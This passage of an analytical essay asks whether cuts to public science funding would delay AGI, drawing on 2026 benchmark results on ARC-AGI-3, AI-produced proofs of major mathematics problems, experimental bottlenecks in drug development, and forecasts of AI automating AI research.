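François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, complained in a 2024 interview that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room." He thought progress had been faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI but they tried more directions. His estimate of a thousand is surely too high, since conference submissions grew only 24-fold, but the keyword data do show the narrowing he described.

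Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also complained that money for basic AI research is hard to get, although his fame helps him raise it. DeepMind opened a laboratory around his group in Edmonton in 2017 and closed it in January 2023, when large technology companies were cutting costs. A company that has spent billions on one approach usually gains more from improving it than from funding a rival approach.

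Investors, though, have put billions of dollars into rivals, far more than the Prague panel of 2018 would have expected, since it thought AGI too distant for private money. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without a product, about a third of NSF's annual budget for all of science. Sutskever has said that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field now has to return to research. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end for reaching human-level AI, left Meta and raised about $1 billion in 2026 for a company that trains systems to predict how the physical world behaves. Liquid AI, which grew out of MIT research on small networks inspired by a worm's nervous system, raised $250 million in 2024. Chollet also has a start-up, so he has an interest in persuading people that language models are not enough.

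A famous researcher can raise plenty of money for a different approach. Sutskever and LeCun made their names with work that universities or a telephone monopoly supported, much of it when few people were interested. An unknown 30-year-old with an unfashionable idea can't raise a billion dollars, and the NSF grant that might once have supported the first five years of work is now harder to get. If the next approach needs that kind of start, premise 6 still has some force.

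Computing costs may keep such a person out even with a grant. In September 2026, running OpenAI's new model once through the test described below cost about $26,000, a tenth of what a standard NIH grant pays in a year. But new ideas don't usually need full-scale testing at first. The Montreal group used ordinary university laboratory equipment to show that attention worked, and Google later found out how much more it could do.

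### Whether AGI needs a new approach

In early 2025, 76 percent of those who gave a view in a survey by AAAI, the field's main scientific society, said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey covered 475 people, about two thirds of them academics and a fifth from companies. François Chollet's *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) went further, stating in its abstract that large-scale pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) had "plateaued on true generalization." The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his alternative as systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions, much as a programmer would.

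In March 2026 his organization, ARC Prize, released a test of this ability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small game-like worlds without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach that goal in few moves. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1 percent at first. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI.

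The rise took about six months. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its separate reports, except the standard-setup scores for the two November models, which come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
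| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ mainly in what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the other setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to win.

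Critics object that the higher scores depend on software built around one company's model, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports several of these complaints. The gap between the columns matters for premise 5 because people who expect a new paradigm often say that current models can't learn from experience after training. On this test, an engineering improvement, better handling of memory, was enough to bring the score close to perfect, though learning a job over several months may need something more.

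Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI closer. His change of mind counts for more than most because he had said in advance what would impress him. Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game as it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that neural networks need built-in rules and symbols, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating. He also regretted that outsiders know so little about how the system works.

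Without knowing that, we can't say whether OpenAI scaled up known methods or found something new, but either answer weakens the argument about AGI. If known methods were enough, the case for premise 5 is weaker than it looked in 2025. If the company found a new idea, it did so with private money, which counts against premise 6. I lean toward the first explanation, because models from Google and Anthropic also passed 97 percent within ten weeks, and the two companies could hardly have copied a secret paradigm that quickly.

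As ARC Prize itself acknowledges, a perfect score on this test is not AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares GPT-6 Astra's results with that definition. In September the model scored 59 percent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41 percent on one that involves automating whole workflows. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nevertheless suggested that people may look back on this model as the moment AGI arrived.

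Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new paradigm. If the Transformer was one, companies have already produced a new paradigm without a public grant. If it was only an improvement to neural networks, then everything from AlexNet to GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to a single paradigm, and improvements within it have taken AI much further than most respondents to the 2025 survey expected. Something essential may still be missing, but the survey is no longer good evidence of that, and nobody has shown that improving current methods will stop short of AGI.

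### Cuts would have to take effect before AGI arrives

Even if both premises are true, a cut delays AGI only if its effects arrive first. Suppose an agency turns down a proposal in 2026 that would have led to a crucial paper in 2028. The loss begins to matter once companies would have put that paper to use:

year of effect = 2028 + years from paper to use

The ideas in the first table give some idea of how long that takes.

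| Idea | Paper | Major use | Delay | Same delay from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years | 2054 |
| Long short-term memory | 1997 | Google Translate, 2016 | 19 years | 2047 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | Popular image generators, 2022 | 7 years | 2035 |
| Attention | 2014 | Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 2031 |

The shorter delays are probably the better guide, since the older ideas had to wait for faster chips and more data. On that basis, if AGI arrives before about 2031, the cuts of 2025 and 2026 could hardly delay it by preventing new ideas. They could have an earlier effect by reducing the number of researchers, because a student who doesn't get a place in 2026 can't join any laboratory a few years later. But companies can hire from other countries, and they attract applicants more easily than most employers.

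If AGI is 20 or 30 years away, the cuts have plenty of time to affect when it arrives. People who think AGI needs a new paradigm usually expect it to take that long, so their worry about funding is consistent with their timeline. Someone who expects AGI within five years has little reason to think NSF's budget will affect the date, and more reason to worry about how the cuts will affect astronomy.

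Funding cuts also don't erase research that has already been published. Lu and colleagues worry about exhaustion, but they think the seeds of the next breakthrough are almost certainly in the field already. Backpropagation was in print for decades before it transformed AI, and companies now have the money and computers to retry many old ideas.

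## Whether AI systems can do the research themselves

Between September and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The two companies paid for the work, although none of the problems would obviously lead to a product. Arrow and Nelson expected firms to neglect this kind of research. The systems got very different amounts of human help.

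| Result | Announced | Company | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem solved | September 8 | OpenAI | Staff organized the agents and passed ideas between them |
| Unique Games Conjecture proved, among hundreds of other results | October 6 | OpenAI | Mostly a single prompt per problem |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | October 26 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | None to the core algorithm, according to Anthropic |
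| Riemann hypothesis proved | November 20 | Anthropic | A mathematician chose the approach and worked with the model for about six weeks |

### How much people helped

The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* credits OpenAI with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. About 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, took 88 hours to find such a flow, a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a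 computer checks every step.

OpenAI's staff made several important decisions. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also shared each group's best ideas with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars. Three million dollars would pay for 12 standard NIH grants for a year.

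OpenAI gave its model much less help with most of the 722 manuscripts it posted in October. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so if each family answers one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's Pro service, a figure that presumably excludes failed attempts. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and warned that others without a Lean proof might contain errors.

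One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Her opinion is evidence against the view that AI can only recombine people's existing ideas.

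The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches so that they satisfy a list of rules, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that any method needs at least

2^(δn)

steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. If δ were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the time. With the new method, the number of extra switches it takes to double the time keeps growing. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* reports that the two companies' models reached nearly identical refutations on the same day, October 16. More than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, by Anthropic's estimate, but the new method is still too demanding to have much practical effect.

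The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the important zeros of a function encoding the prime numbers all lie on one line. If true, it limits how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for that count is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts ruled out zeros beyond a certain distance from the line, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed the proof with Claude in mid-November. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that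 people and AI might complete one by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He suggested combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found a situation where they might carry over. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts of number theory he had not mastered. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean because he couldn't yet explain all of it in an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

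People can have a correct proof without understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the Lean code independently and wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Readers of the guide still have to rely on the code for 13 steps. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would have preferred a person to refute it and explain the thinking behind the proof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

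### Why companies pay for theorems

Executives say curiosity motivates them. Demis Hassabis told The Economist that he wanted to understand the universe, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said "We just genuinely care about this endeavour." The results are also good publicity. Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge announced his proof. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. OpenAI said it had published the Navier–Stokes proof to show how fast its models were improving, and that it did not intend to claim the prize.

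Profit plays a part too, mostly in biology. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded as an offshoot of DeepMind, has 17 possible drugs in development.

The Economist thinks AI companies have their models do research mainly because it improves the models. Companies now train models partly by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers. Models have outgrown most existing tests, but unsolved problems are hard by definition, and the proof-checking software Lean can check a proposed proof. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI tried more open problems after its model had reached the limit of the company's usual mathematics tests.

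If that is the main reason, these companies have found a way around Arrow's problem. They can make money from a theorem without owning it, because they sell the model that proved it. Publishing the theorem may help sales. Premise 2, that firms will not replace public funding, is therefore wrong for at least part of mathematics.

AI companies prefer problems where success is easy to recognize, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold, and have little reason to maintain a telescope or follow 10,000 patients for 20 years. They could also lose interest in pure mathematics if training on it stopped making their models better at other work. One person inside an AI company told The Economist that whether training in one field improves a model's work in others is an "existential" question. Early research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University is encouraging, since training a model on questions about protein folding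 also improved its general reasoning.

### What experiments still limit

A computer can check a proof on its own, but most claims about cells, materials or stars need an experiment or an observation. Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, shows how long that can take. The company took about 18 months, until early 2021, to choose a biological target and design the molecule. In September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). Testing would then have taken about nine years, six times as long as the design.

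If AI does part of a project s times faster, and that part used to take a share p of the total time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

For rentosertib, p is 1.5/10.5, or about 14 percent. Designing the drug ten times faster would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.15, and designing it instantly by 1.17. AI could help more by choosing better drugs, because most candidates fail in trials. If twice as many succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines.

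The same limits apply to the gene-editing tool that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in September as a potential successor to CRISPR. Claude helped find it, but researchers will have to establish that it works safely in patients before it can replace CRISPR. The first CRISPR treatment was approved 11 years after the 2012 paper that showed how to cut chosen stretches of DNA. In physics, a model might quickly work out what colliding black holes do to space, but it could not have detected gravitational waves without the instruments that public agencies funded for decades.

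Better AI could therefore make public money for experiments more valuable. Suppose a field can test 20 ideas a year and one in ten is right, so it makes two discoveries. If AI suggests better ideas and three in ten are right, the field makes six. A 30 percent cut in testing would then lose the field 1.8 discoveries a year, compared with 0.6 without AI.

It is less clear how good AI is at choosing which ideas to test. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI models propose answers to research questions from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Then 6,749 of the papers' authors rated the proposals. When AI models rated the same proposals, their scores matched the scientists' only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models were also less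 likely than people to propose that two things are unrelated, which is often true.

These models were much weaker than the ones that solved the problems of autumn 2026. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and nobody tested whether the ideas they liked were correct. The study is therefore better evidence that ideas are hard to judge without an experiment than that current AI judges them badly.

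### Little change in most papers up to 2025

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in research papers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences.

The frequency of some words changed sharply. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent, including "underscore," and 199 became less frequent, including "good." But most other trends largely continued. Topics stayed about as varied in mathematics and physics, while those in computer science had been narrowing since well before 2022. Papers kept becoming more alike in structure and listing more references. In Asia, the growth of author teams in computer science accelerated, a clearer break from the earlier trend.

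The study's title is broader than these measures support, because they describe how scientists write and collaborate rather than what they discover. The data also end before the results of autumn 2026. Even if included, OpenAI's 719 remaining manuscripts would make up only about 0.3 percent of a typical year's papers in the sample and would barely affect the averages. The study does suggest that AI had not yet changed what most scientists work on.

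The findings on medicine are less reassuring. Bao and colleagues analyzed 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences and found that after ChatGPT's release, fewer papers reported finding no effect, and the range of medical research eventually narrowed. Bekkerman and colleagues also found biomedical papers becoming more alike, but traced most of this to standard passages about licensing and authors' roles. Such passages may not explain the narrowing that Bao and colleagues found, since abstracts seldom contain them.

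### What AI companies got from the public

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. The archive's managers estimate that working out a structure costs roughly $100,000 on average, so replacing those structures would cost about $17 billion. Public agencies paid for much of the original work. Biologists collected most of the structures for other reasons, long before AI could use them.

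The mathematical results also depended on earlier research. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba, of a public research institute in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for flows that break down, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to look for them without simulations in his 2021 thesis. He and Córdoba combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that broke down, but the force driving the fluid was too irregular to satisfy the terms of the prize. OpenAI's agents found a solution with a smooth force.

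Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The agents might have found another route without their work. OpenAI's proof came only five years after the thesis. If AI can use new research this quickly, then at least in mathematics, a cut in public funding could affect discovery much sooner than the long delays in medicine suggest.

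Alpöge held an NSF position at Columbia before he joined Anthropic, according to Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?*. His proof builds on Mathlib, a free library of computer-checked mathematics written by volunteers, many of them academics. Lean began at Microsoft, and a focused research organization now maintains it with donors' money. Companies can keep using this existing work for years after a budget cut, but the cut also prevents theses and measurements they could have used later.

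### Results that companies keep to themselves

OpenAI also has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It finished a Lean version in October but did not publish the proof, leaving that decision to five physicists, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, complains in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement is unclear about exactly what OpenAI proved. The group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results asked it to publish the details immediately.

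Publication matters even when a computer has checked the proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result contains a different argument from the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is right, but someone who reads only the paper won't see the argument the computer checked. Outsiders could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had released both.

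Companies have a better reason to withhold some findings about cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret. Publishing an attack before banks and governments can replace the affected systems could do great harm. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent findings. Aaronson wrote in November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back at least one major result, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026). But the restriction also stops other mathematicians from using the ideas behind the findings, and counts of published discoveries will not include them.

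University researchers may also become more secretive. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on fluid equations with Alpöge, partly with OpenAI's models, when OpenAI heard rumors of their progress and began its own attempt. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that the company had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies looking at it, but says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries. Those who decide they can't will have to choose between protecting their ideas and using the best models.

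### AI research on AI

AI research has some of the advantages of mathematics, because researchers can often test a new training method on a small model within days. Large training runs, however, still need expensive chips and take weeks. If coding takes a third of the time in an AI project and AI does it ten times faster, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of only 1.43 times. AI can therefore write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much.

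Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One of its new models had scored above the long-run trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

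But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The situation may have changed in the few weeks after the October report, or AI's help may matter without yet having shifted the overall trend. The report is the stronger evidence for the period it covers because it relies on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu has new models to promote.

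The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that AI will be fully able to develop better AI systems by 2028.

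The group relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is weak evidence for such a precise date. But people who doubted that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems were badly wrong in 2026, so the forecast is worth taking seriously. If it is right, AI systems could soon be searching for the next paradigm in AI.
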